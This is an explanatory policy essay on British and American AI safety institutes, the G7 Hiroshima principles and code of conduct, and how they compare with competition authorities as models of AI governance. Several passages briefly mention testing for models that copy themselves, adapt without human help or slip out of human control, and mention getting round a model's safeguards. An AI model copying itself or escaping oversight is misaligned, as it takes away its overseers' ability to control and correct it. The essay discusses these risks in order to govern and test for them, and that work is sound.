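# Government AI safety institutes and the G7 Hiroshima principles as a model for international AI governance

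## What testing bodies, the G7 and competition authorities can do

Government AI safety institutes are public bodies whose technical staff test the most capable AI models, in some cases before public release. Britain founded the first (the UK institute) in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The United States set up its own (the US institute) soon afterwards. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and by October 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

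The Hiroshima principles date from the same weeks as the British institute. On 30 October 2023 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies in which the European Union also takes part, agreed eleven guiding principles for companies that train "advanced AI systems", the G7's term for the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of conduct sets out actions for putting the principles into practice. The Hiroshima Process is named after the summit in Japan where the work began that May.

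The UK government promised in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that the institute's evidence would lay the foundations for "technically grounded international governance". In a 2025 statement reproduced in its *Hiroshima AI Process*, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, similarly credited the G7 code with critical progress in shaping international standards. How far either arrangement can serve as a model for other countries depends on what it can require of companies. Competition authorities, which enforce the law against monopoly abuse, collusion and harmful mergers, can require much more from many of the same firms.

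### Why governments knew less than the companies

The models at issue are foundation models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson, Adeli and colleagues, 2021) gave that name to models that learn from broad data and that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. One of its examples was GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. *AI Foundation Models* (2023), by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, explains that in training, software breaks a huge body of text or images into small pieces called tokens, and the model learns how probable each token is in relation to the others.

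Building such a model takes immense amounts of data and computing power, while adapting one can take no more than typing instructions into it, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023). So a few firms build the models and many others build products on top of them. Bommasani and colleagues warned that every product built on a model inherits its defects. Examining the model is therefore an efficient but incomplete way for a government to check for flaws. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in *Safety first?* that tests of a model such as GPT-4 reveal very little about the safety of an app that runs on it, because safety also depends on the setting and on how people behave around the system.

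Lawmakers have trouble defining how broad "broad data" must be. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) considers some examples. A general collection of web text clearly qualifies and a set of weather records clearly does not, but no available wording separates such cases satisfactorily. Any rule for "the most capable models" therefore needs a further test to determine which models it covers.

In early 2023, officials did not know what each new model could do. Nobody can tell this from a model's design, because scale alone brings out new abilities, as Bommasani and colleagues noted, so the model has to be tried on tasks. A structured test of this kind is called an evaluation. It may measure what a model can do or how well its safeguards work, meaning the measures that stop a released model from helping with dangerous requests. Developers could run evaluations before release, but officials mostly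 got access to a new model at the same time as the public.

The UK government described the resulting gap in the institute's founding paper. Few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced models, the companies that made the models did most of that work themselves, and no outsider could verify the results. Developers had no clear channel for reporting their findings to government, while competition law and worries about intellectual property limited what they shared with one another. Meanwhile, the CMA wrote in May 2023 that the capabilities and use of foundation models had "accelerated dramatically" in six months, and Michelle Donelan, then Britain's science secretary, called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment".

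To judge whether a model gives useful help with a nerve agent, for example, a tester has to know the right answer, and states keep much of that knowledge secret. For this reason, the UK government argued that only governments could run evaluations that bear on national security. Governments and companies each needed what the other had, and in 2023 no law required either to share it.

### Testing institutes

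A testing institute addresses this problem with staff and computing power. The UK's AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In October 2026 the institute said on its website that it had over 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that recruits would have "priority access to top models".

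Companies give the UK institute access to their models by agreement. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make them share a model and relies on their goodwill. Only new legislation could change this. The institute also does not decide what happens after a test. When the UK government founded the institute, it said the institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system as "safe" and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. The US institute began in a similar position, inside a standards agency of the Commerce Department, and obtained models through agreements with developers.

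A company can therefore decline a test, or take one and release the model despite the testers' objections. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when public and company assessments differ. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute had already cited press reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give the UK institute the early access it had asked for.

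Some observers regard the lack of power as an asset. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, from the Tony Blair Institute think tank, argues that the UK institute should not become a regulator, since that would threaten its standing as a trusted, independent technical body. The argument has some force, because a company may speak more freely to scientists who cannot punish it. Even the MPs who want tough new rules propose giving legal powers to a different body and leaving the institute to supply the technical evidence.

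### The G7 and the OECD

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union joins its meetings. China, where many of the leading open models are developed, is not a member. The group has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. Its presidency passes to another country each year, and that country's civil servants run the meetings and prepare the texts.

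G7 declarations are political statements that impose no legal duty on companies or on the governments that agree to them. A principle gains legal force only if a parliament or the EU legislates, and a government that never turns it into law faces embarrassment at most.

Work begun under one G7 presidency depends on the next to continue it. The Hiroshima Process has passed from Japan (2023) to Italy (2024), Canada (2025) and France (2026), and according to CAIDP each successor reaffirmed and extended it. But the emphasis has shifted. Under Canada, the leaders launched a roadmap for AI adoption and used the Hiroshima Process as the basis for its part on trust.

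The G7 relies for continuity on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, including all seven G7 members, with a permanent staff in Paris that collects data, drafts standards and compares national policies. In March 2024, G7 ministers in Trento asked it to develop tools for monitoring how organisations apply the code of conduct. The OECD's resulting *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, open since February 2025, arranges a standard set of questions around the code's eleven actions. Organisations that choose to take part describe their own practices. The ministers' request covered only organisations that had committed themselves voluntarily, so the OECD has no mandate to pursue others.

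### Competition authorities

Britain's competition authority, the CMA, is an independent government department with statutory powers. It can order a company to produce documents and answer questions, and fine it for failing to comply. Fines for breaching competition law can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. The CMA can also block a merger or undo a completed one. In 2022 it ordered Meta, the owner of Facebook, to sell Giphy, a library of animated images that Meta had already bought. Companies can challenge such decisions before a specialist tribunal. The European Commission has comparable powers. The US Federal Trade Commission can order companies to hand over information but usually goes to court to stop a merger.

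Competition authorities can use these powers only for a narrow purpose. When the CMA opened its review of foundation models in May 2023, it limited the review to competition and consumer protection. It left to others the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work) and the wider problem of alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), except where these affected consumers. A competition authority can demand a developer's contracts with its cloud supplier if they bear on a case, but it has no mandate to find out whether the developer's model can help someone build a weapon.

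Competition authorities also receive information on different terms than safety institutes do. The CMA told companies that it might use their answers to the review in enforcement or pass them to another enforcement authority or regulator, but that legislation restricts what it may share or publish. The UK institute is neither a regulator nor an enforcer, so its testers could not count on seeing those answers.

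| Body | Legal basis | What it can demand | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing institute (the UK institute, November 2026) | No statute of its own; part of a government department | Nothing; it asks developers for access | The institute goes without the model, and the developer breaks no law |
| G7, with the OECD's help | Political agreement between governments | Nothing; it invites companies to follow the code and to report | No penalty; the company has no published report |
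| Competition authority (the CMA) | Acts of Parliament, chiefly the Competition Act 1998 and the Enterprise Act 2002 | Documents and answers relevant to its competition, merger and consumer work | Fines |

### Voluntary commitments and binding law

A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company has no legal duty to make or keep. Binding law imposes a duty whether or not the company agrees, and gives some authority the power to enforce it. However, a company that advertises a voluntary promise and then ignores it may breach the ordinary law on misleading customers.

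According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce risks continuously, protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattack, and report serious incidents promptly. The G7 code includes many of the same measures, but nobody can fine a developer under it. Under the Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

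Governments had reasons to begin with voluntary commitments. Ministers can agree a code in months, whereas a statute takes years, and a technical threshold written into an act may be out of date before it applies. For that reason, the Tony Blair Institute, which favours a narrow law on the most advanced models, wants expert authorities to set technical details such as thresholds and reporting formats. Critics answer that voluntary commitments let companies judge their own compliance. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, developers assured MPs in 2026 that they would not release unsafe models, yet the evidence showed that they apply different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether they have met them. CAIDP praised the Hiroshima Process but urged the G7 in 2025 to turn its principles into enforceable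 law.

Britain has moved slowly from voluntary testing towards binding rules. The Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* records that, in reply to an earlier committee, the government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and promised to consult on binding rules for the companies behind the most powerful models. The government also planned to put its AI safety institute on a statutory footing, though the aim was to strengthen its voluntary role. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still found no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI. It called for one, with a new regulator that could pause high-risk training or prohibit a release.

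On 19 October 2026 the government tabled a narrower power as an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help the government learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Commentators disagree about its scope. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and sanction them if they refuse. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a right to gather information after an incident in which someone lost control of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself. He adds that a minister, asked in the Commons for an example of what the clause would catch, could not readily give one. The government's own description is closer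 to Miller's reading, but much will depend on the secondary legislation still to come.

Binding rules may delay new AI models or keep them off the market. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. She attributes this to regulatory friction. But Britain had no statute on advanced AI, so other laws or commercial choices must account for at least part of its 7%.

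### Five questions for judging a model of governance

Anyone who proposes these arrangements as a model for governing AI internationally can put five questions to them.

- Access to AI systems: which AI systems can an outside body examine, how early and how thoroughly, and who can withdraw permission?
- Independence: are the people who judge a system free of pressure from the company that built it and from any government with a stake in the answer? Britain's stated aim in 2023, in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, was that developers should not be "marking their own homework".
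- Coverage: which countries and companies take part, and do they include those that make the most capable models? Most of these come from firms in the United States and China, outside Britain's legal reach, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observed.
- Comparability: did the people who produced two sets of results, whether test scores or company reports, use methods and terms close enough for a reader to set one beside the other? In 2023 the UK government found no common standard of quality or consistency in developers' own safety research.
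- Consequences for non-compliance: what does a company or a government lose if it refuses to take part, or if it makes a commitment and then breaks it?

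## May to December 2023: The G7 agrees principles and a code for AI developers

### The Hiroshima summit

The G7 leaders met in Hiroshima from 19 to 21 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. On the first day, they discussed generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound on request, at a working lunch of about 80 minutes that also covered the world economy and trade. Japan's Cabinet Office, in *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023), records that the leaders agreed on the need to govern the technology in line with G7 values and told their ministers to report back before the end of the year. Governments were under pressure to act. RTÉ reported that creators were accusing AI companies of scraping their material without permission, and that OpenAI's chief executive had told American lawmakers that week that regulating AI was essential.

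In their communiqué of 20 May, the leaders asked ministers to establish the "Hiroshima AI process" through a G7 working group, together with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body that runs practical AI projects. They suggested five topics: governance, intellectual property, transparency, foreign disinformation and responsible use. The list did not include weapons or cyberattacks. Before any principles were drafted, the leaders also recognised that "approaches and policy instruments" for trustworthy AI "may vary across G7 members", wording that the G7 repeated in December.

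### From ten principles to eleven

The OECD first surveyed G7 governments about the risks and opportunities of generative AI, and published the answers in September as *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). Their main concerns included transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, and security and safety. Philippe Dufresne, Canada's privacy commissioner, later told a parliamentary committee that disinformation had ranked first, copyright second and privacy third, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

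G7 ministers published a first list of ten possible principles in their statement of 7 September 2023. Most of the final headings are recognisable in it, but some of the wording was softer. For instance, developers would "endeavor" to find and fix flaws after release, and the principle on sharing information did not mention incidents. The list contained nothing on training data, and ministers said only that they would continue to consider copyright and data protection.

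By 13 October the G7 had a draft of eleven principles, the last of them on data, and the European Commission had opened a survey on it. The public had one week to comment, until 20 October (Covington, 2023). Connected by Data, a British campaign group, proposed a further principle, that developers support the involvement of affected communities in governing and overseeing AI (Davies, *Response to EC Consultation on Draft G7 Guiding Principles*). The G7 did not add it. The nearest equivalent in the final texts is a line in the code of conduct about working with community groups to identify "priority challenges", which concerns the uses of AI rather than its oversight.

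On 30 October, G7 leaders welcomed the finished principles and code in their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023). They called on developers to commit to the code and told ministers to complete a wider policy framework by the end of the year. The announcement came amid what DLA Piper, in *G7 publishes guiding principles and code of conduct for artificial intelligence* (2023), called a "flurry" of government initiatives: a White House executive order on AI, negotiations over the EU's AI Act, and the AI Safety Summit that Britain was about to host.

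### What the principles ask and what the code adds

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* and *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* share eleven headings. The Guiding Principles give a short explanation under each heading, and the Code of Conduct repeats most of that explanation and adds actions. Both apply to "the most advanced AI systems", but neither sets a threshold of computing power or capability for identifying them, so each developer decides for itself whether it is covered.

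Under principles 1 and 2, developers should identify, evaluate and mitigate a system's risks before and after release, using both their own testers and independent outsiders. After release, they should also watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and patterns of misuse. The code expands the first principle with a list of seven kinds of risk and some conditions on how testing is done. It also adds methods to the second principle for getting outsiders to report flaws, such as bounties, contests and prizes.

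On public reporting, principle 3 calls for a transparency report on every significant new release, covering what the system can do, where it fails and which uses are suitable. The code specifies what such a report should include, for example:

- details of the evaluations done for safety, security, societal and human rights risks;
- the system's capacities and its significant limitations;
- an assessment of its effects on safety and society, such as bias or threats to privacy;
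- the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to expose its weaknesses.

Under Principle 4, developers should share evaluation reports and information on dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards with one another, governments, civil society and academics. This is directly relevant to the reporting gap that the UK government had described. In the code, the G7 widened the group to include "relevant public authorities, as appropriate", and asked developers to set up or join bodies that work on common safety standards. It did not name an authority to receive reports or set a deadline or format, and it added that reporting should protect intellectual property.

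Under principle 5, developers should write, apply and disclose policies for governing AI and managing its risks, including privacy policies. The code adds that they should update these policies regularly and train staff in them.

Principle 6, on security, is the most concrete part of the code. Among other assets, it covers a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission and can often remove its safeguards. Under the code, developers should keep the weights in a suitably secure environment with limited access, have a process for managing vulnerabilities, and run an insider threat detection programme in line with the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets.

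Under the seventh principle, developers should help users recognise AI-generated content where technically feasible, for example with a watermark (a signal embedded in the content itself) or with provenance data that identifies the model or service that created it. The code adds little to this apart from a request to collaborate and invest in research.

Under principles 8 and 9, developers should prioritise research into reducing societal, safety and security risks, and direct advanced AI at problems such as the climate crisis, global health and education. The code adds research topics, including protecting children, preventing disinformation and limiting AI's own environmental impact. Developers should also support education that helps the public understand these systems.

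Principle 10 is about developing and adopting international technical standards. The code lists testing methods, content labelling, cybersecurity policies and public reporting as areas where developers could use them. If companies adopted shared testing standards, outsiders could begin to compare their test results.

Principle 11, the last, covers data protection. Under it, developers should manage the quality of training data to reduce harmful bias, support "appropriate transparency" about their datasets and obey the law. The code adds techniques for training on data without exposing personal details, and encourages safeguards for privacy and copyright. But it is weaker than the principle on dataset transparency, because it drops the principle's sentence on the subject and mentions transparency only as one measure that developers "could" take.

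### Testing before release, from principle to practice

The G7's provisions on testing before release matter most for comparing its approach with that of the government institutes. Under principle 1, developers should take "appropriate measures" to deal with risks, including before a system reaches the market. The code also calls for testing in secure environments and at several checkpoints, in particular before release. Testing should combine methods and involve independent outsiders as well as staff. Developers should document the work and try to keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable.

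The code also lists dangers to look for, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It covers risks to health and safety, including a system's capacity to control physical equipment or interfere with critical infrastructure. The other dangers are discrimination and other harm to individuals and communities, threats to democratic values and human rights, and a chain reaction that could affect an entire city or field of activity.

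Several of these go well beyond the topics in the May mandate, which included copyright and disinformation. The additions, such as weapons and self-copying models, probably came from a promise that seven American AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. The companies agreed to look for many of the same dangers, and parts of the code closely follow the wording of their promise.

Suppose a developer suspects that a model it is training could help someone make a biological weapon. To follow the code, its staff might write difficult laboratory questions and test the model on them halfway through training and again at the end. They might then hire an outside firm to try to extract dangerous answers despite the safeguards. If the firm succeeded, the developer could retrain the model to refuse such requests, or block them with a filter, and repeat the test. Finally, it would record the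 tests and changes, release the model and include the results in the transparency report.

The code leaves almost every decision to the developer. Its staff choose which of the listed risks to consider, because organisations only "commit to devote attention to the following risks as appropriate". They choose the outside firm, how long it works and whether it sees the model without safeguards. They also set the score that counts as dangerous and judge whether the mitigation is "appropriate". The code comes closest to a prohibition in its introduction, which declares unacceptable any development or release that would "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". But the developer also judges what is substantial, and no test result obliges it to hold a model back.

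As a result, two companies can follow action 1 in very different ways. One might give its own staff and a single consultant a week with the finished model, while another might test at five checkpoints and invite a government institute to take part. By September 2025, companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had described their risk management under the G7's reporting framework, and the OECD (2025) found that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated methods, including adversarial testing. This suggests that companies take the subject seriously, but it doesn't show that they test equally thoroughly.

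### What changed between the draft and the final text

The G7 published its consultation draft, *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* (2023), only 17 days before its leaders welcomed the revised text. The eleven subjects stayed the same, but several details changed.

| Subject | Draft, 13 October 2023 | Final principles, 30 October 2023 | Effect |
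|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "advanced AI systems, such as foundation models and generative AI" | "the most advanced" systems, foundation models included | Narrower scope |
| Human rights | Developers should not build or release systems that "violate human rights" | The phrase is gone; "substantial risks" to human rights remain unacceptable | Looser |
| Information to share (4) | Safety risks, dangerous capabilities, attempts to get round safeguards | Adds evaluation reports | Stricter |
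| Security (6) | Protect weights, algorithms and servers | Adds datasets | Stricter |
| Content labelling (7) | Labels for AI content, "without including user information" | Labels "where technically feasible"; they "need not include" user information | Looser, and weaker on privacy |
| Training data (11) | "Controls and audits", with safeguards on personal data, copyright material and data that could create harmful capabilities | "Measures and protections"; developers "are encouraged" to manage data quality | Much looser |

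Principle 11 lost more of its draft content than any other. One way to stop a model from helping with a nerve agent is to remove the relevant chemistry from its training data. The draft had moved toward this by including safeguards on data "which could result in harmful model capabilities". The final principles omit these safeguards. The code covers personal data and copyright again, but not dangerous data. The G7 also dropped audits, the only word in the draft principle that implied somebody would check the developer's work.

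The G7 did not publish its reasons for these edits. Some make practical sense. Watermarks on text are easy to remove, so "where technically feasible" may simply reflect the state of the technology. The texts also show signs of haste. The final principles changed the draft's requirement that states "ensure" full respect for human rights to "promote", but the code that the leaders welcomed on the same day still has "ensure". Whatever the reasons, most of the substantial changes gave developers more discretion.

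### The December framework

On 1 December 2023 the G7's digital ministers met by video. The seven countries and the EU took part, with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI as guests (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Results of the G7 Digital Technology Ministers' Meeting*, 2023). The ministers adopted the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework, which combines the OECD's September report, the guiding principles, the code of conduct and project-based cooperation.

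The first three parts mostly already existed. The fourth covers practical work, much of it under way elsewhere. The G7's ministerial statement of 1 December 2023 lists a "Global Challenge" to test ideas for countering disinformation, a planned centre of the Global Partnership on AI in Tokyo, and existing agreements between some members, such as an arrangement on AI between the United States and the EU. Ministers expected the projects to help evaluate tools for tracing content to its source and labelling it as AI-generated. The list does not include a joint project to test models for dangerous capabilities.

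In September, ministers had promised principles for deploying and using advanced AI systems. The G7's new *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors* applies the same eleven principles to everyone who builds, supplies or uses these systems, "when and as relevant and appropriate", because only developers can follow some parts. A hospital that buys an AI system, for example, cannot protect model weights it does not hold, but it can monitor the system for errors and report them.

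It also adds a twelfth principle, on trustworthy and responsible use. Actors should improve their own understanding of AI and, where appropriate, that of others, including how it can worsen risks such as disinformation. They should also share information about new risks and vulnerabilities. The ministers made clear that people who use open-source advanced AI are not exempt. This matters because anyone can download and modify an open model, after which its developer has little control over it. But a principle addressed to every user depends even more on goodwill than one addressed to a few large companies.

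Ministers also agreed a work plan for Italy's presidency in 2024. They would seek support from governments outside the G7, encourage more developers to commit to the code, publish a list of those that did and, with the OECD, propose tools for monitoring them. On 6 December the leaders endorsed the results in the G7's *Joint Statement—Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders Statement* (2023), calling the framework the "first successful international framework" to contain principles and a code for advanced AI. Agreeing a text among eight parties in under seven months was a diplomatic success, but the code was five weeks old, too recent for anyone to know whether it had changed what developers did.

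### Why Japan, the EU and the United States could all sign

A short clause in the principles allows jurisdictions to take "their own unique approaches" to implementing them. The September statement had more explicitly allowed members to use "legal frameworks", "voluntary commitments", other instruments or a combination. A government could therefore follow the text equally well by putting the principles into a statute, publishing them as guidance or leaving them to companies.

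The EU needed this freedom because it was about to pass a binding law. The European Commission said in *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) that the principles and the voluntary code would "complement, at international level" the rules in the AI Act, and its president, Ursula von der Leyen, endorsed the leaders' statement. In the consultation form that EY (2023) completed, the Commission had already assured respondents that the G7 principles would have "no impact" on the Act or the negotiations over it. The EU could therefore accept a looser G7 text without weakening the Act.

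The United States, by contrast, had no general federal law on advanced AI, and the Biden administration was relying on an executive order and promises from companies. The G7 code was non-binding and closely resembled those promises, so it asked little more of American developers than they had already accepted, and it needed no vote in Congress. Japan also relied on non-binding guidelines for AI at the time, and as the G7's president it had an interest in finishing the year with an agreement. These motives are inferred from the two countries' policies, since the G7 texts do not include either government's reasons.

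The clause made agreement possible by removing most of what the members might have disagreed about. It also means that readers can infer very little from a country's signature about what companies there must do.

### Are the principles too general to breach?

The usual argument for voluntary commitments is that they can be agreed quickly, and this holds for the G7, which went from mandate to code in just over five months. The National Law Review said in 2023 that an international treaty on AI would be "years, if not decades, in the making", because governments would first have to resolve competing views and political tensions.

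The G7 can also revise the texts as the technology changes. It called both living documents and promised to review them. It presented the code as guidance for developers to follow while governments worked on more lasting and detailed rules. A code that fits many legal systems can give countries outside the G7 something to adopt without rewriting their laws.

The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, notes in *AI for Good* that the code allows for flexibility and innovation but relies heavily on the willingness of companies and governments to adopt and enforce it.

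A more serious objection is that even a willing company cannot tell whether it has complied, and a critic cannot show that it has not. The word "appropriate" appears five times in action 2 of the code, which consists of a heading and one paragraph. Under this action, developers should take "appropriate action" on vulnerabilities and keep "appropriate documentation" of incidents. A company that does very little can claim that its risks required no more. If no conduct would break a commitment, the public learns nothing from a company's claim to honour it. The vagueness also weakens one of the few legal remedies, the ordinary law against misleading customers, because a court cannot easily find that a company lied when it promised to do what it considered suitable.

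Lawyers work with general standards all the time, and courts give those standards a usable meaning by applying them. No statute lists everything a doctor must do to take reasonable care, but courts have applied that standard to thousands of cases, and later courts can follow their decisions. The G7 has no court or other body with the job of ruling on whether a developer's testing was good enough, so "appropriate" remains as vague as it was in 2023.

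Some parts of the code are specific enough that a company could clearly breach them. Anyone can check whether a company has published a transparency report for a major new model, whether the report includes red-teaming results and whether the company has disclosed a risk policy. A developer that released a powerful model with no report at all would plainly have failed to follow action 3. Security arrangements are harder for outsiders to check, but an auditor allowed inside the company could check whether it restricts access to its model weights and has a programme to detect insider threats.

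The G7 also expected to add monitoring. In the principles, it promised tools to help developers "stay accountable", and this promise later led to the OECD's reporting framework. If enough companies explain publicly what they consider appropriate, readers can compare their answers and see which ones differ from the rest. Common practice could then clarify some of what the text leaves vague.

This answers the objection for public reporting and, in part, for security. It works least well for testing before release, because the public usually sees only the results a company chooses to publish. An outsider would need access to the model and the skill to test it to judge whether the company's testing was adequate, and the G7 code guarantees neither.

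## 2023 to August 2024: Britain and the United States found their institutes

In the summer of 2023, while G7 officials were still drafting their principles, Britain began hiring people who could test advanced AI systems. The body that hired them had started a few months earlier with a different purpose.

### The Frontier AI Taskforce

On 24 April 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and Michelle Donelan announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. They modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's Covid vaccines. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would go towards foundation model infrastructure and buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. The taskforce was to give Britain "sovereign" capabilities and spread the technology through the economy. Safety mattered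 in this plan largely because businesses and the public would be slow to adopt models they did not trust.

By June the emphasis had shifted to safety. Sunak (2023), in *PM London Tech Week speech*, described the same £100 million as more funding for AI safety than any other government was providing. He also announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. This wording was ambiguous, because early access lets a tester examine a model before its public release, while priority access may mean only a faster or fuller connection to one already released. A week later, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

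Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, became the taskforce's chair that month. In September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, "frontier AI" being the British term for the most capable models. Hogarth wrote in the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023) that when he arrived, only one of the science department's roughly 1,500 civil servants was a frontier AI researcher. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused his PhD to join.

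Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience at the frontier of AI. The total rose from 3 in June to 50 in early September, and Hogarth (2023) put it at 150 by the end of October. This total reflects whom the taskforce had hired and is weak evidence of how good its tests were. But hiring was the hardest part of the job, because AI companies paid far more and offered more prestige. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," Hogarth wrote in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023). Recruits came from DeepMind, Microsoft and several non-profit research groups.

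By the end of October the taskforce also had eleven partner organisations, including ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could copy themselves and adapt without human help, and Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm. Its advisory board included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, as well as the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The intelligence officials gave the taskforce access to the secret knowledge needed for weapons-related testing.

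The taskforce was legally an ordinary part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, though Hogarth called it "a start-up inside government". The department's most senior civil servant answered for its spending, ministers answered to Parliament for its work, and the usual Treasury controls and conflict-of-interest rules applied. Hogarth reported to both the prime minister and the science secretary. This arrangement needed no legislation, so the taskforce could start work within weeks. It also meant that the taskforce would judge AI companies while its own department was responsible for attracting them to Britain.

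Model access took longer than hiring. In September Hogarth wrote that the companies had committed to "deep model access", but at the end of October, more than four months after Sunak's announcement, he wrote that the taskforce was still working with them to secure it.

### The testing promises at Bletchley Park

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledges that AI poses significant risks. On the second day, ten countries, the EU and the main AI developers met to discuss testing. The developers were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and its DeepMind unit, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Rappler reported that China did not attend that session or join the agreement on testing.

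The participants agreed to less than the publicity suggested. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the session's official statement, leaders and companies "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models, before and after release. Governments planned to invest in their own testing capability, work towards shared methods and standards, and share results with other countries where a model would be in use, if they could do so safely. Developers accepted a responsibility to devise and conduct safety tests. No company promised in the statement to hand over a particular model, and the statement did not specify how early testers would get access, for how long, or whether they could examine a model with its safeguards switched off.

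British officials described the outcome in stronger words. The UK government wrote in the summit's closing summary that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next models before release. Hogarth (2024) wrote in *AI Safety Institute* that companies had agreed at Bletchley that governments should test their models before release. A developer that later declined a test could fairly answer that it had agreed only to collaboration in general. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) noted at the time that nobody had made clear which models would be tested, or when.

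The statement also divided the work among governments. Each government recognised its growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries". American companies made most of these models, so the American government was mainly responsible for overseeing tests of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Countries where people only used the models kept the right to protect their citizens, and could hope to receive test results. Britain wanted to test everyone's models, so it had a strong interest in an American partner.

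In the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), Sunak presented the agreement as building on the G7's Hiroshima Process. The agreement complemented the G7 code, published three days earlier, which called for testing by independent outsiders but did not name any. At Bletchley, governments offered to do that testing.

The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* quotes Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, as saying that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability". Axios reported that civil society groups urged governments to regulate well-established harms first, and that executives of medium-sized technology companies resented that the invitation list was limited to the makers of the largest models.

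### The British institute's mandate

Sunak had announced on 26 October that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute. On the day the summit closed, Donelan sent Parliament the institute's founding paper, which made its mission to keep Britain and the rest of the world from being surprised by fast, unforeseen progress in AI. This is a modest aim for a safety institute, because a government can be well informed about a dangerous model and still be unable to do anything about it.

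The paper gave the institute three functions:

- Evaluating advanced AI systems. Early tests would cover dangerous uses such as cybercrime and weapons, harms to society such as manipulation and bias, the strength of safeguards, and the possibility that people might lose control of a system.
- Research on AI safety. This included improving evaluations themselves, since testers may underestimate what a model can do, and building tools that regulators could use.
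- Exchanging information, on a voluntary basis, among governments, companies, academics and the public.

Under the third function, the institute might act as a "trusted intermediary" between companies that could not easily share safety findings with one another. It also meant to share its own results "appropriately" with policymakers, regulators, companies, other governments and the public, and it would decide what was appropriate.

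The institute had a wide scope. It could examine open-source models and narrow systems built for one task, if these had a high potential for harm. The paper put both AI safety and AI security in scope from the beginning, more than a year before the institute put "security" in its name.

The government promised to fund the institute each year until the end of the decade at the taskforce's 2024–25 level, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money. The institute would also have priority access to a new national network of supercomputers, which it needed for research on large models. Its first task was to prepare a process for testing the models that companies expected to release in 2024.

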